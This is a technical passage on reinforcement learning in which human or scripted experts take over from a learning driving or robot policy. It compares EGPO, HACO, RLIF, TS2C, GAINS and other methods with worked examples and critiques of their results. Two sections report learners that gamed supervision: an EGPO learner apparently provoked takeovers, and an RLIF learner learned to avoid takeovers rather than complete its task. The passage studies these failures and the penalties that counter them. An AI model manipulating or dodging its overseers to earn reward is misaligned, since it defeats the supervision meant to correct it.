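$$b\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\left[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\right]$$

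The penalty lowers the values of actions the learner would choose and raises those of recorded actions. In a lookup table, setting the derivative for each action to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y - b\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

The fraction is the importance ratio. It is 20 for keeping straight at the road's edge, so the value of that action falls from −10 to $-10-19b$. It is 0.21 for steering back, so that value rises from 1 to $1+0.79b$.

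CQL can therefore overrate individual actions, but its average over the learner's own choices is never too high if the targets are accurate. That average falls by $b$ times

$$\sum_a \frac{(\pi(a|s)-\mu(a|s))^2}{\mu(a|s)}$$

which *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies as the Pearson chi-squared divergence. It is zero when the two policies match and about 15 for the original learner at the edge. Kumar and colleagues also prove a version for estimates from limited data, in which the penalty weight must be large enough to outweigh sampling error. The required weight shrinks as the data grow.

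The practical version of conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers a soft maximum of the value estimates over all actions, so the highest estimates fall the most. On several data sets collected from people, CQL was the only method tested that did better than plain imitation.

Bootstrapping spreads pessimism just as it spreads overestimates. Suppose the learner has improved and steers back 95% of the time, which is worth 0.45 on average. With $b = 1$, CQL estimates this average as −0.45. One step before the edge, driving on then appears worth −0.41, although its true value is 0.405. If a detour worth 0 were available, the learner would wrongly choose it over driving on.

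### How EGPO penalises the learner's actions

Peng and colleagues adapted CQL to takeovers. In EGPO, the critic minimises

$$b\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B}^E,\;a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B}^E,\;a\sim\pi^E}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{B}}\left[(y-Q(s,a))^2\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the whole buffer and $\mathcal{B}^E$ contains only the takeover records. The average over $\pi$ uses actions sampled from the current learner in takeover states, and minimising it lowers the values of those actions. The average over $\pi^E$ has a minus sign, so minimising the loss raises the values of the expert's actions in the same states. The squared error is SAC's ordinary loss, applied to every record, whoever was in control.

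States from the learner's own steps are used only in ordinary training, so the penalty doesn't directly tie the learner to its old actions in those states. The penalty requires examples of the expert's actions but not their probabilities, so a human's recorded corrections are enough.

With the executed frequencies of 0.04 and 0.96 as the data weights, the values at the road's edge become

$$Q(\text{straight}) = -10 - b\,\frac{0.8-0.05}{0.04} = -10 - 18.75\,b$$

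$$Q(\text{back}) = 1 - b\,\frac{0.2-0.95}{0.96} = 1 + 0.78\,b$$

The penalty pushes equally hard on both actions, in opposite directions. Its effects differ because the squared error resists in proportion to the number of records, and keeping straight has 4 records in 100, while steering back has 96. The penalty therefore changes the values of rare actions most. At $b = 3$, the weight used in EGPO, keeping straight falls to about −66 and steering back rises to 3.3. (The rewards in MetaDrive have a different scale, so these figures illustrate only the imbalance.)

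The penalty also has a larger effect when takeover states make up a smaller share of the buffer, because it averages over takeovers alone, while the squared error averages over the whole buffer. If the road's edge made up only a tenth of the buffer, the estimated value of keeping straight would fall by $187.5b$.

If the expert never keeps straight, no squared-error term counteracts the penalty. In a table, the value of keeping straight then falls without limit as long as the learner gives that action any probability. With $b = 1$ and a step size of 0.1, it falls by 0.08 per update at first, so a harmful initial estimate of 5 drops below 1 within about 50 updates. This corrects the learner's ranking of the two actions without a crash, but the value no longer estimates a return. A neural network's shared weights limit the fall, but they can also lower the values of similar actions that are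 good.

For a beginner, it makes little difference whether the penalty favours the expert's actions or all executed ones. The difference grows as the learner improves. The table uses only data collected with the current learner:

| Learner steers back | Action | Value under CQL (mixture) | Value under EGPO's loss (expert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Keep straight | $-10-19b$ | $-10-18.75b$ |
| 20% | Steer back | $1+0.79b$ | $1+0.78b$ |
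| 95% | Keep straight | $-10-19b$ | $-10$ |
| 95% | Steer back | $1+0.05b$ | $1$ |
| 98% | Keep straight | $-10-19b$ | $-10+30b$ |
| 98% | Steer back | $1+0.02b$ | $1-0.03b$ |

When the learner steers back 95% of the time, it matches the expert and EGPO's penalty cancels out. At 98%, it makes fewer mistakes than the expert, so the loss raises the value of the expert's mistakes. Only one record in 1,000 shows keeping straight, so there is little data to counter this increase, and any penalty weight above about 0.37 gives crashing a higher value than steering back. Older records contain more crashes and would weaken this effect, which would stop once the learner made mistakes as often as the expert.

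Kumar and colleagues warn that CQL's lower bound isn't guaranteed if the penalty raises the estimated values of actions drawn from any distribution other than the data policy. The bound fails in this example with $b = 1$, where the 98% learner's estimated average is 1.35 although no action earns more than 1.

### The driving experiment

Peng and colleagues tested EGPO in MetaDrive, with 100 scenes for training and 50 others for testing. They trained each version with five random seeds for about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving. In the tests, the learner drove without a guard, and each collision with a vehicle, cone or warning triangle added 1 to the cost of the drive.

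| Method | Return | Cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 388.4 ± 10.0 | 0.56 ± 0.35 | 0.85 ± 0.05 |
| EGPO without the conservative term | 378.0 ± 6.8 | 0.43 ± 0.54 | 0.80 ± 0.08 |
| CQL on expert recordings | 374.0 ± 8.9 | 0.24 ± 0.30 | 0.72 ± 0.11 |
| SAC with a penalty for collisions | 346.5 ± 16.5 | 8.68 ± 3.34 | 0.68 ± 0.10 |
| DAgger | 346.2 ± 22.6 | 0.67 ± 0.23 | 0.66 ± 0.12 |
| Plain imitation | 362.2 ± 6.4 | 0.13 ± 0.17 | 0.57 ± 0.12 |
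| The expert itself | 392.4 ± 99.5 | 1.26 ± 0.57 | 0.86 ± 0.05 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that removing the conservative term harms performance and makes training less stable. The success rate was 0.05 higher with the term, but the spreads overlap. If the spreads are standard deviations over the five runs, this difference has a standard error of about 0.04, so the term's true effect on success could plausibly be anything from a small loss to a gain of about 0.15. Detecting a real difference of 0.05 in four experiments out of five would take about 28 runs of each version. The returns support the term slightly more strongly. The average cost was lower without the term, but that difference is well within the noise.

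Even a reliable gain would have two possible explanations, because removing the term eliminates both the pessimism about the learner's actions and the incentive to prefer the expert's. To separate them, the experiment would need a version that only imitates the expert during takeovers. It would also need a version with ordinary CQL on the whole buffer to test whether the expert is a better reference than the mixture.

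Even without the conservative term, EGPO had a higher average success rate than CQL trained on 250,000 steps of expert driving. This suggests that extrapolation error was manageable here without a dedicated correction, although both versions of EGPO also penalised takeovers, so the comparison doesn't test plain SAC on guarded data. The conservative term seems to have modestly improved a system that already worked, and the experiment doesn't show that guarded learners need it.

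### When the expert is mediocre

In the main experiment, the learner ended up about as good as its expert, so keeping it close to the expert did little harm. Peng and colleagues also trained EGPO with experts that completed only 60% and 30% of test drives. Worse experts led to lower returns and higher costs during training. The researchers suspect that such experts take over chaotically and disrupt exploration. The expert both drives during takeovers and supplies the actions whose values the loss raises, so the experiment doesn't show which role did the damage.

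The offline experiments show more directly that staying near bad data can hurt performance. On recordings of a simulated running robot taking random actions, TD3+BC scored 10.2, while CQL and Fisher-BRC, which both put a penalty on the critic, scored 21.7 and 32.2. Fujimoto and Gu also found that TD3 did well without imitation on some random data sets.

A mixture can be a poor reference too. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that CQL performed worse on two simulated robots as the proportion of random actions rose in a data set that also contained expert actions. Part of the drop may be due to having less expert data. Early in training, a guarded buffer is a similar mixture because many of the learner's own steps are poor.

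*Hybrid Policy Optimization from Imperfect Demonstrations*, by Yang, Yu and colleagues, introduces HYPO, which trains a separate guide policy to imitate the expert and penalises the learner's KL divergence from it. Early on, the expert is much better than the learner, so staying close to the guide guarantees some improvement. This guarantee depends on the expert's advantage over the learner and disappears once the learner catches up. HYPO therefore lowers the penalty weight during training, and the guide gradually also learns from the learner's own experience. The learner uses PPO, so the experiments don't test this schedule with a replay buffer.

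A schedule also applies the same regularisation weight in every state. A learner may be able to ignore the expert on an open road long before it can do so at the edge of the road.

### Imitation that depends on the record

Ashvin Nair and colleagues proposed a more selective rule in 2018 for a simulated robot arm. The actor imitated a demonstrated action only if the critic rated it above the actor's own choice:

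$$\text{imitate } a^E \text{ in } s \quad\text{only if}\quad Q(s,a^E) > Q(s,\pi(s))$$

This rule works well at the road's edge when the critic's values are correct. The actor copies a correction worth 1 when it would otherwise keep straight, and ignores the expert's mistakes when it would steer back. But if the expert never keeps straight there and the critic wrongly values doing so at 3, the rule turns imitation off because 1 is less than 3, just when the correction is needed. The penalty is meant to protect the learner from the critic's errors, but here such an error turns the penalty off.

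*Hundreds Guide Millions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a small set of trusted expert demonstrations to set how strongly the policy imitates each record in a much larger data set. Its method, GORL, trains a guiding network to choose these strengths. In each round, GORL makes a trial update to the policy, checks how well the updated policy imitates the trusted demonstrations, and adjusts the guiding network to improve that imitation. It then makes the real update with the new strengths. Records that push the policy in the same direction as the trusted demonstrations get more weight.

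GORL's guiding network receives only the current distance between the learner's action and the recorded one, so two records at the same distance get the same regularisation strength, even if one is a rescue and the other a mistake. GORL improved several offline methods on standard benchmarks, including TD3+BC, CQL and implicit Q-learning. Its near-optimality theorem, however, concerns how closely imitating a small expert sample approximates imitating unlimited expert data. GORL helps when a large data set is mediocre and a few good demonstrations exist, but it doesn't identify where the trusted expert is wrong. Takeovers would make an incomplete trusted set because they mostly show recoveries.

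### Constraints that follow the human's consistency

Zhao and colleagues loosen the constraint in states where the human's corrections vary. Their method, SiLRI, uses the Gaussian fitted to the interventions, whose average action in a state is $m(s)$. The actor minimises

$$\frac{-Q(s,\pi(s)) + \lambda(s)\,\|\pi(s)-m(s)\|^2}{1+\lambda(s)}$$

A separate network sets $\lambda(s)$. $\lambda(s)$ rises when the learner's action is further from the human's average action than the spread of the corrections allows, and falls otherwise. The actor follows only the critic at $\lambda = 0$, while at $\lambda = 9$ the imitation term has nine times the weight of the critic's value.

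On the decorative knot, SiLRI succeeded in all 15 test trials. HIL-SERL, which stores interventions in the same way but adds no constraint, never succeeded, and HG-DAgger succeeded in 53% of trials. On a bin-closing task, Zhao and colleagues also tried giving the imitation term a constant weight of 0.5. The policy learned quickly at first, but its performance dropped as more poor corrections arrived. Removing the term delayed learning by about 13 minutes but did not lower final performance much.

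A person may be precise in one direction and careless in another during the same correction. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, therefore fit a separate tolerance to each dimension of the action. A frozen vision-language-action model proposes a movement, and the learner adds an adjustment. A correction model, trained on past interventions, predicts how a human would change the proposal and how much such changes vary. If $m_i$ is the predicted human action in dimension $i$ and $\sigma_i$ its spread, the learner's action $a$ should satisfy

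$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i-m_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} \le \epsilon$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions. A deviation of 0.1 contributes 4 to the sum if the spread is 0.05, but only 0.44 if it is 0.15. In the phone-charging task, the spread of human corrections varied about threefold across the seven joints of the arm, so the strength of the constraint varied about ninefold.

BEE can only learn these corrections if the record keeps both the proposed and the executed action. RLT, the main method in the comparison, overwrites the stored proposal with the human's action and uses one imitation strength for every dimension. DSRL adjusts the frozen model's random input and takes no human corrections during training. The success rates in per cent were:

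| Task | Before reinforcement learning | DSRL | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0 | 93.3 | 58.3 | 100.0 |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0 | 13.3 | 21.7 | 85.0 |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7 | 31.7 | 73.3 | 90.0 |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3 | 30.0 | 76.7 | 90.0 |
| Average | 38.8 | 42.1 | 57.5 | 91.2 |

Humans controlled 30.5% of training steps on average with BEE and 49.0% with RLT. The best evidence for separate tolerances comes from the snack task, where a version of BEE with one tolerance per state did far worse than the full method, although it matched the full method on the charger.

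Every method used the same total amount of robot data, 90 episodes for each real task. RLT reached 96.7% on the charger with about three times as much online data, so part of BEE's advantage there is speed. Each success rate comes from three rounds of 20 trials, which measures variation between tests but not between training runs. SiLRI scored zero on the snack and bowl tasks, but it started without the pretrained movement model, so those results don't compare the two kinds of constraint. DAgger, which did start from that model, lowered success on the charger from 90% to 63.3% by imitating the corrections.

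Consistency is only a proxy for quality. An expert that always stays behind a slow car is perfectly consistent, so SiLRI and BEE would impose a tight constraint and discourage overtaking. If a skilled human passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the actions vary widely, so both methods would relax the constraint and leave the choice to the critic, even though every correction was good.

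### A gate that compares the two actions

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, return to the critic's judgement but make the decision gradual. For each correction, they compare the value of the human's action with that of an action the current learner would choose. A network called a gate learns to output

$$g(s) \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(Q(s,a^E)-Q(s,a)\right)}}$$

The gate is close to 1 when the critic clearly prefers the human's action and close to 0 when it clearly prefers the learner's. In states where the robot acted alone, training pulls the gate towards 0. The actor then minimises its usual loss plus a term proportional to

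$$g(s)\,\big(\|a-a^E\| - \|a-a^{\text{refused}}\|\big)$$

This moves the learner's action $a$ towards the correction and away from the proposal the human refused. When the critic's values at the road's edge are correct, the gate is almost fully open. If the critic's estimate for keeping straight is wrongly 3, the gate falls to 0.12, so OHP-RL has a milder form of the 2018 rule's weakness.

Mo and colleagues trained a real robot arm on three tasks and tested it without human help:

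| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Pushing a ball | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Moving a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |

A gate fixed at 0.5 lowered success on the bell task from 100% to 76%. Another version aimed for 0.5 in every intervention state, whatever the critic's values, and reached 100%, but took 3.0 seconds per attempt instead of 2.4. Varying the pull between states was apparently enough for success on this task, without the critic's comparison. The comparison may have made the movements more efficient, but the task is too easy to show whether it prevents the learner from copying bad corrections.

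In one test, coarser corrections from the expert reduced SiLRI's success rate more than OHP-RL's. The operator moved the arm to a generally safe area instead of back towards the path for carrying the sandbag. SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%. These corrections were safe but didn't advance the task, much like those of a controller that brakes to a halt. SiLRI's learner copies such movements from a fitted model of the human, whereas OHP-RL can reduce their influence when the critic estimates a higher value for another action.

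## Should a takeover count as a bad outcome?

A learner that is reliably rescued may have little incentive to avoid trouble. Suppose the expert at the road's edge never makes a mistake and earns 1 for a smooth correction, while the learner's clumsier correction earns 0.8. If the system credits each reward to the action the learner proposed, proposing to keep straight earns 1, because the expert then takes over and steers. That is 0.2 more than the learner earns by steering back itself. After training, when nobody takes over, the same proposal incurs a penalty of 10.

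Something similar happened in EGPO when Peng and colleagues removed the part that discourages takeovers. When the learner was tested without the expert, the success rate fell from 0.85 to 0 in all five runs, and the average return fell from 388 to 38. The expert had taken over extremely often during training, and the learner drove straight towards the edge of the road. The effect is far larger than the variation between runs, unlike the effect of EGPO's conservative term.

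Peng and colleagues attribute this failure to the learner deceiving the expert into taking over. Missing data may also have contributed, since the critic's training data contains few of the crashes that the refused proposals would have caused. The conservative term did not prevent the failure. A takeover penalty can help under either explanation, because it gives a refused proposal a bad consequence that the critic can learn without a crash.

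### A limit on takeovers and a price that adjusts

EGPO sets a limit $C$ on the number of takeover steps and maximises the return subject to it. With $c_t = 1$ during a takeover,

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le C$$

A multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ turns the limit into a price per takeover step. The program then needs to know how many takeovers an action will lead to, so it trains a second critic, $Q^C$, in the same way as the first but with the takeover flag in place of the reward:

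$$y^C = c + \gamma\,Q^C(s',a'), \qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot|s')$$

The actor maximises $Q - \lambda Q^C$, plus SAC's usual bonus for randomness. At $\lambda = 2$, an action with a value of 10 and three expected takeover steps scores 4, which is less than the 6 scored by an action with a value of 6 and no expected takeover steps.

The price has to rise when takeovers exceed the limit and fall when they become rare. The standard method adds a little to $\lambda$ after every iteration in which takeovers are too frequent. This tends to overshoot, because $\lambda$ keeps rising until takeovers drop below the limit and is still high afterwards. EGPO instead uses a PID controller, a common device in engineering that also powers thermostats and cruise control. With $\delta_i$ for the excess over the limit in iteration $i$,

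$$\lambda_i = K_p\,\delta_i + K_i\sum_{j\le i}\delta_j + K_d\,(\delta_i - \delta_{i-1})$$

The three terms respond to the current excess, the accumulated excess and the latest change in the excess. Peng and colleagues set the weights to 5, 0.01 and 0.1, and $C$ to 20. If the excess falls from 40 steps to 30, this formula lowers $\lambda$ from about 200 to about 150, while simple accumulation would raise it further. Without the controller, training was highly unstable and the success rate was 0.67.

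The takeover signal can replace most of the task reward. When Peng and colleagues set every environment reward to zero, EGPO still completed 79% of test drives, more than any of the imitation methods they tested. However, their expert was a trained policy with a fixed takeover rule, so its signal was much more consistent than a person's.

### Fewer takeovers, smaller shift

Penalising takeovers also brings the data closer to what the learner would collect alone. The earlier bound on state shift depends on $F(s)$, the probability of a takeover in each state. Its average over the guarded data is $(1-\gamma)$ times the expected discounted number of takeover steps, which EGPO limits to $C$. Substituting this into the bound gives

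$$\|d_\mu - d_\pi\|_1 \;\le\; 2\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big] \;\le\; 2\gamma C$$

With $C = 20$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the right-hand side is 39.6. The distance can never exceed 2, so the bound guarantees nothing unless the limit is about one discounted takeover step per drive or lower. EGPO's penalty probably reduces the shift, since it moves the learner's proposals towards ones the expert accepts, but its limit doesn't ensure that the remaining shift is small.

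### Learning without a task reward

If takeovers carry this much information, a designer might not need a task reward at all. RLIF, a method from 2023, replaces the task reward with −1 for the step just before a takeover begins and 0 for every other step, then runs ordinary off-policy reinforcement learning. The expert's corrections don't have to be good, as long as the expert steps in at informative moments. RLIF outperformed DAgger-style imitation in simulation and on real robots, especially when the experts were poor.

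The weakness of a reward that only penalises takeovers is that any behaviour that avoids them earns the maximum return of 0. Even a parked car would earn it, unless the supervisor also took over from cars that make no progress.

HACO, the driving method of Li and colleagues, also uses what the human did. Its critic minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(y - Q(s,\hat a))^2 + c\,\big(Q(s,a) - Q(s,a^E)\big)\Big], \qquad y = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[Q(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi(a'|s')\right]$$

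During takeovers, the second term lowers the value of the refused proposal $a$ and raises the value of the human's action $a^E$. The first term contains no reward and spreads these values backwards through the data, along with a bonus for randomness weighted by $\alpha$.

HACO needs a takeover cost as well, because these values describe a car with a human on board. The cost depends on the angle between the two actions:

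$$C(s,a) = 1 - \frac{a\cdot a^E}{\|a\|\,\|a^E\|}$$

The cost ranges from 0 for actions in the same direction to 2 for opposite ones. For example, if the learner steers 0.1 right and accelerates by 0.5 while the human steers 0.4 left and brakes by 0.3, the cost is 1.75. A second critic estimates the total of these costs over time, and the actor subtracts that estimate from the first critic's. With this method, the learner reached the 83% success rate described earlier after 30,000 steps of guarded driving, without receiving a task reward.

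Proxy value propagation, by Peng, Mo and colleagues, gives the critic fixed targets instead. During a takeover, it adds the loss

$$\big(Q(s,a^E) - 1\big)^2 + \big(Q(s,a) + 1\big)^2$$

and bootstrapping without a reward carries the labels to the other states. In HACO, nothing in a lookup table stops the value of a refused action from falling for ever if the action never reaches the environment. Here it settles at −1. People used the method with several control devices to train agents on different tasks, including driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*.

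Both methods assume that the human's action is better than the one it replaces, whereas RLIF assumes only that the timing of the takeover is informative.

### Late, early and mistaken takeovers

People's timing is unreliable, and if someone takes over after the learner has begun correcting itself, a constant penalty punishes the right action. HACO's cost depends on the angle between the human's and the learner's actions, so it avoids this problem when both are steering and braking in the same direction, where the cost is close to zero. Li and colleagues found that this cost worked better than a constant one. They also apply it only to the first step of each takeover, because that is the action the human objected to. But the angle ignores strength, so a correction in the right direction isn't penalized even if it is ten times too weak.

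The delay between a mistake and the takeover can be long. When Zhang and colleagues had people mark the same failure videos repeatedly, 39% of one operator's marks differed by 20 to 50 frames, and another 13% by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds. At ten actions per second, a 3.3-second delay puts RLIF's penalty 33 steps after the mistake. Bootstrapping carries the penalty back, but with $\gamma = 0.97$ only 37% of it reaches the mistake, and the steps in between receive more, although they may have been harmless.

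A takeover may also not follow from any single mistake, since the people in *Q-OIL*'s study tended to take over when progress stalled. Their takeovers didn't reliably help either. *Q-OIL* found that, relative to a trained reference policy, 83% of the takeovers made slower progress towards the goal and 30% moved the robot further from it.

Simulated experts can hide these problems. *Q-OIL* ranked six learning methods under human supervisors and under three simulated ones. HG-DAgger looked better when the simulated supervisor responded to bad individual actions, while HIL-SERL, which adds takeovers to the buffer without a penalty or bonus, looked better with random takeovers. A simulated supervisor that responded to stalled progress gave the same ranking as the human supervisors. The human ranking came from only four people and two tasks, so this match could partly be luck, but the disagreement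 between simulated supervisors is reason enough for caution about results that rely on just one.

### Taking over only when the expert would do better

Xue and colleagues change the switch so that a takeover means more. Their method, TS2C, doesn't ask whether the learner's action resembles the expert's. It estimates how much return the learner's choice would lose if the expert drove from the next step on:

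$$T(s) = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad V^{\pi^E}(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q^{\pi^E}(s,a)\right] > \varepsilon$$

Otherwise the learner stays in control. In the original road's-edge example, the expert averages 0.45 and the learner −7.8. That gap exceeds 1.2, the threshold used in the driving experiments, so the expert takes over. Once the learner steers back on more than about 84% of visits, the gap is below 1.2 and the learner drives. It will still crash on some visits, but those crashes add outcomes to the buffer that a stricter guard would keep out.

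The rule also permits overtaking if it leads to a higher return. However, the estimate assumes that the expert takes the wheel right after the learner's action, so the first move of a good overtaking manoeuvre may still look bad if the expert would drop back behind the slow car halfway through.

The program first has to learn the expert's value function. Xue and colleagues let the expert drive for 50,000 steps with added noise and train ten critics on the resulting data. The expert also takes over when the critics' estimates for the learner's action differ widely, since this suggests that the data don't cover that action.

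TS2C subtracts a penalty of 1 from the step before a takeover. Its target uses the mixed policy's next action, so without the penalty, the value of approaching the edge would include return earned with the expert's help. One step before the edge, that target would be $0.9 \times 0.45 = 0.405$. The penalty lowers it to −0.595, so the learner chooses a detour worth 0. Once the learner is competent enough to keep control at the edge, the penalty no longer applies.

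Theorem 3.4 of their paper limits how much return the guarded car can lose compared with the expert. The proof adds up discounted advantages along the drive, as the derivation of advantage weighting did. On steps where the expert acts, its average advantage over itself is zero. On the other steps, the switch ensures that the learner's average advantage is at least $-\varepsilon$. Adding these up gives

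$$J(\mu) \ge J(\pi^E) - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

In this proof, $\beta$ should be the ordinary takeover rate, not the weighted rate from the state-shift theorem. The appendix drops the factor $(1-\beta)$, which gives a weaker but still valid bound. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound permits a loss of 120. A car that earned 1 at every step forever would have a discounted return of only 100, so the guarantee is weak at these settings. The guarantee also covers only the guarded car, not the learner driving alone.

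For a switch that compares actions, their Theorem 3.3 bounds the return from both sides:

$$J(\pi^E) - \Delta \;\le\; J(\mu) \;\le\; J(\pi^E) + \Delta$$

The printed theorem mistakenly puts the expert's return in the middle of the inequality, but the proof bounds the mixed policy's return. Xue and colleagues conclude that a weak expert holds such a system back. But $\Delta$ grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the upper bound is usually too loose to rule anything out. The overtaking example and the experiments are better evidence for their conclusion.

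In those experiments, Xue and colleagues used strong, medium and weak driving experts, taken from different stages of one training run. TS2C converged within 200,000 steps to a similar return with all three, and its learners outperformed the imperfect experts. EGPO did much worse with the medium and weak experts. TS2C also had fewer accidents during training. The two methods differ in several ways, but TS2C performed poorly when given an action-based switch, which suggests that the switch is an important cause of the gap. Removing the takeover penalty also worsened TS2C's performance.

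In simpler tasks, comparing actions may be enough. EGPO was the best method on Pendulum, where the action is a single number and the expert's action is close to the best one. It performed poorly on two simulated walking robots, where good actions can be far from the expert's.

### Two replies to inconsistent people

Zhang and colleagues accept that the timing of takeovers is noisy and try to make the critic robust to it. GAINS gives a reward of 10 for success and a penalty of 1 for a safety violation or the step before a takeover. The same action may or may not prompt a takeover, depending on the supervisor's attention, so GAINS learns a distribution of returns for each action. Each of its two critics predicts 25 points of this distribution, and GAINS drops the highest two of the 50 predictions from the training target to limit overestimation.

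When the robot acts, GAINS samples several actions and picks the one with the best average over the lower part of its return distribution. Suppose one action returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise, while another always returns 8. The first has the higher average, 8.9, but its lower half averages 7.8, so GAINS chooses the second.

On a simulated task of pushing boxes to their targets, GAINS succeeded in 94% of attempts, a reported improvement of 44% over RLIF and 67% over HIL-SERL. Zhang and colleagues gave RLIF the task reward too, so the gain isn't just due to knowing the goal. When the robot executed a single action sampled from its policy instead of comparing several, success was 13.4% lower and training involved 28 more safety violations. In these simulations, people chose when to intervene but trained policies supplied the corrections, so the results test robustness to bad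 timing but not to bad actions. On two real robot tasks, where people also supplied the corrections, GAINS passed 90% success within an hour.

*Q-OIL* takes the opposite approach and rewards takeover steps. The actor follows the critic that includes the bonus $b$, while both critics bootstrap from the one without it, as described earlier:

$$y_{\text{task}} = r + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'), \qquad y_{\text{bonus}} = r + b\,c + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

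In simulation, performance was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. With a single critic, higher bonuses made performance worse, and in a small grid world the learner got stuck instead of reaching the goal.

A bonus for corrections and a penalty for provoking them don't contradict each other, because they apply to different actions:

| Method | Effect of a takeover | Steps affected | Task reward? |
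|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | Cost with an adjustable price | Every takeover step | Yes |
| HACO | Cost from 0 to 2, depending on direction | First takeover step | No |
| Proxy value propagation | Value of 1 for the human's action, −1 for the refused one | Every takeover step | No |
| RLIF | Reward of −1 | Step before the takeover | No |
| TS2C | Penalty of 1 | Step before the takeover | Yes |
| GAINS | Penalty of 1 | Step before the takeover | Yes |
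| *Q-OIL* | Bonus | Every takeover step | Yes |

(HACO's critic also prefers the human's action at every takeover step.)

The bonus fades as takeovers become a smaller share of the buffer, but their share falls more slowly than the number of new takeovers. The expert's mistakes also receive the bonus. At the road's edge, a bonus of 0.5 would raise the value of the expert's crashes from −10 to −9.5, which does no harm there but could matter if the choices were nearly equal in value.

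Four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, in 48 runs. *Q-OIL* reached the highest success rates, while RLIF and HIL-SERL failed to learn within 8,000 to 12,000 steps. Tests on real tasks with two robot arms compared *Q-OIL* with a version without its bonus, which imitates corrections alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. *Q-OIL* put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while the version without the bonus never succeeded. It poured coffee beans into a beaker in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the other version, and needed less human help in both tasks. No version combined the bonus with a penalty on the steps before a takeover, so it is unclear whether using both would improve results further.

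### When a program takes over

If human attention is the scarce resource, a program could do most of the rescuing. *UniIntervene* (2026), the predecessor of *UniIntervene++*, watches for stalled progress, much as the people in *Q-OIL*'s study did. It estimates a value $V_t$ that rises from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at success, and compares each step's gain with an expected gain $\epsilon$:

$$R_t = (1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma_r^i\,\big[\epsilon - (V_{t-i}-V_{t-i-1})\big]$$

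With $\epsilon = 0.02$, ten steps without progress at $V = 0.3$ give a risk of about 0.14, ignoring the discount $\gamma_r$. The same stall at $V = 0.9$ gives 0.02, so the program allows longer stalls near the end. When the risk is high, the program looks up a similar past failure, finds a good state the robot later reached, and uses a separate recovery policy to steer the robot there.

On five real tasks, adding this system to HIL-SERL raised average success from 81% to 88% and cut the share of human-controlled steps from 34.3% to 14.6%. Each success rate comes from only 20 test episodes per task, so the drop in human control is clearer than the gain in success. The trigger depends on the value estimate, so a poor estimate makes it fire too early or too late, a mistake that distracted people also make.

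*UniIntervene++* instead penalises a scheduler for using help. The scheduler chooses between the learner, a correction towards a recorded demonstration and a hand-written plan for the task. It receives the task reward minus a penalty for each use of help and for long runs of control. The learner trains on the task reward alone, so it has no direct incentive to avoid actions that lead to takeovers.

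The scheduler must also periodically let the learner act without help for a set number of steps. If the learner makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far, these periods get longer. During them, the learner can make some of the mistakes that a guard would otherwise prevent, although a human can still step in if the robot is in danger.

Average success was 89.7%, compared with 83.7% for both HIL-SERL and *UniIntervene*, and humans controlled 0.77% of training steps. Some form of takeover still filled 56% of the steps, so less human work did not mean less expert data. During training on a ring-moving task, the learner's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from 0 to 88%. A scheduler with fixed probabilities reached 75% success on that task, but no experiment removed the probes alone.

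The comparison with *UniIntervene* may not be entirely like for like. Its human-control rates for tube insertion and whiteboard wiping are the same as in the June paper, but HIL-SERL's rates on those tasks are much higher than they were there. *UniIntervene*'s figures probably come from the earlier runs.

### When avoiding takeovers goes too far

A takeover penalty can also teach the learner to avoid good actions. If the expert always stops the learner from overtaking, the buffer of executed actions has no data on overtaking, but the penalty still lowers its estimated value.

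RLIF shows how this can happen over a whole task. On a simulated cabinet-opening task, Zhang and colleagues compared RLIF's original reward with a version that also rewarded success. The two performed similarly for 3,000 steps, but then the original got much worse. The researchers conclude that the original version had mainly learned to avoid takeovers. GAINS has a milder form of the problem. When it scored actions only by the lowest tenth of their returns, learning slowed, and success at picking up a cube was 10% lower after 4,000 steps than with a less cautious setting.

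The same penalty also weighs more heavily early in a task. With GAINS's rewards and $\gamma = 0.97$, a success 20 steps away is worth 5.4 now, so an action that always triggers a takeover is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 18 percentage points. If success is 50 steps away, the action has to raise the chance by 46 points.

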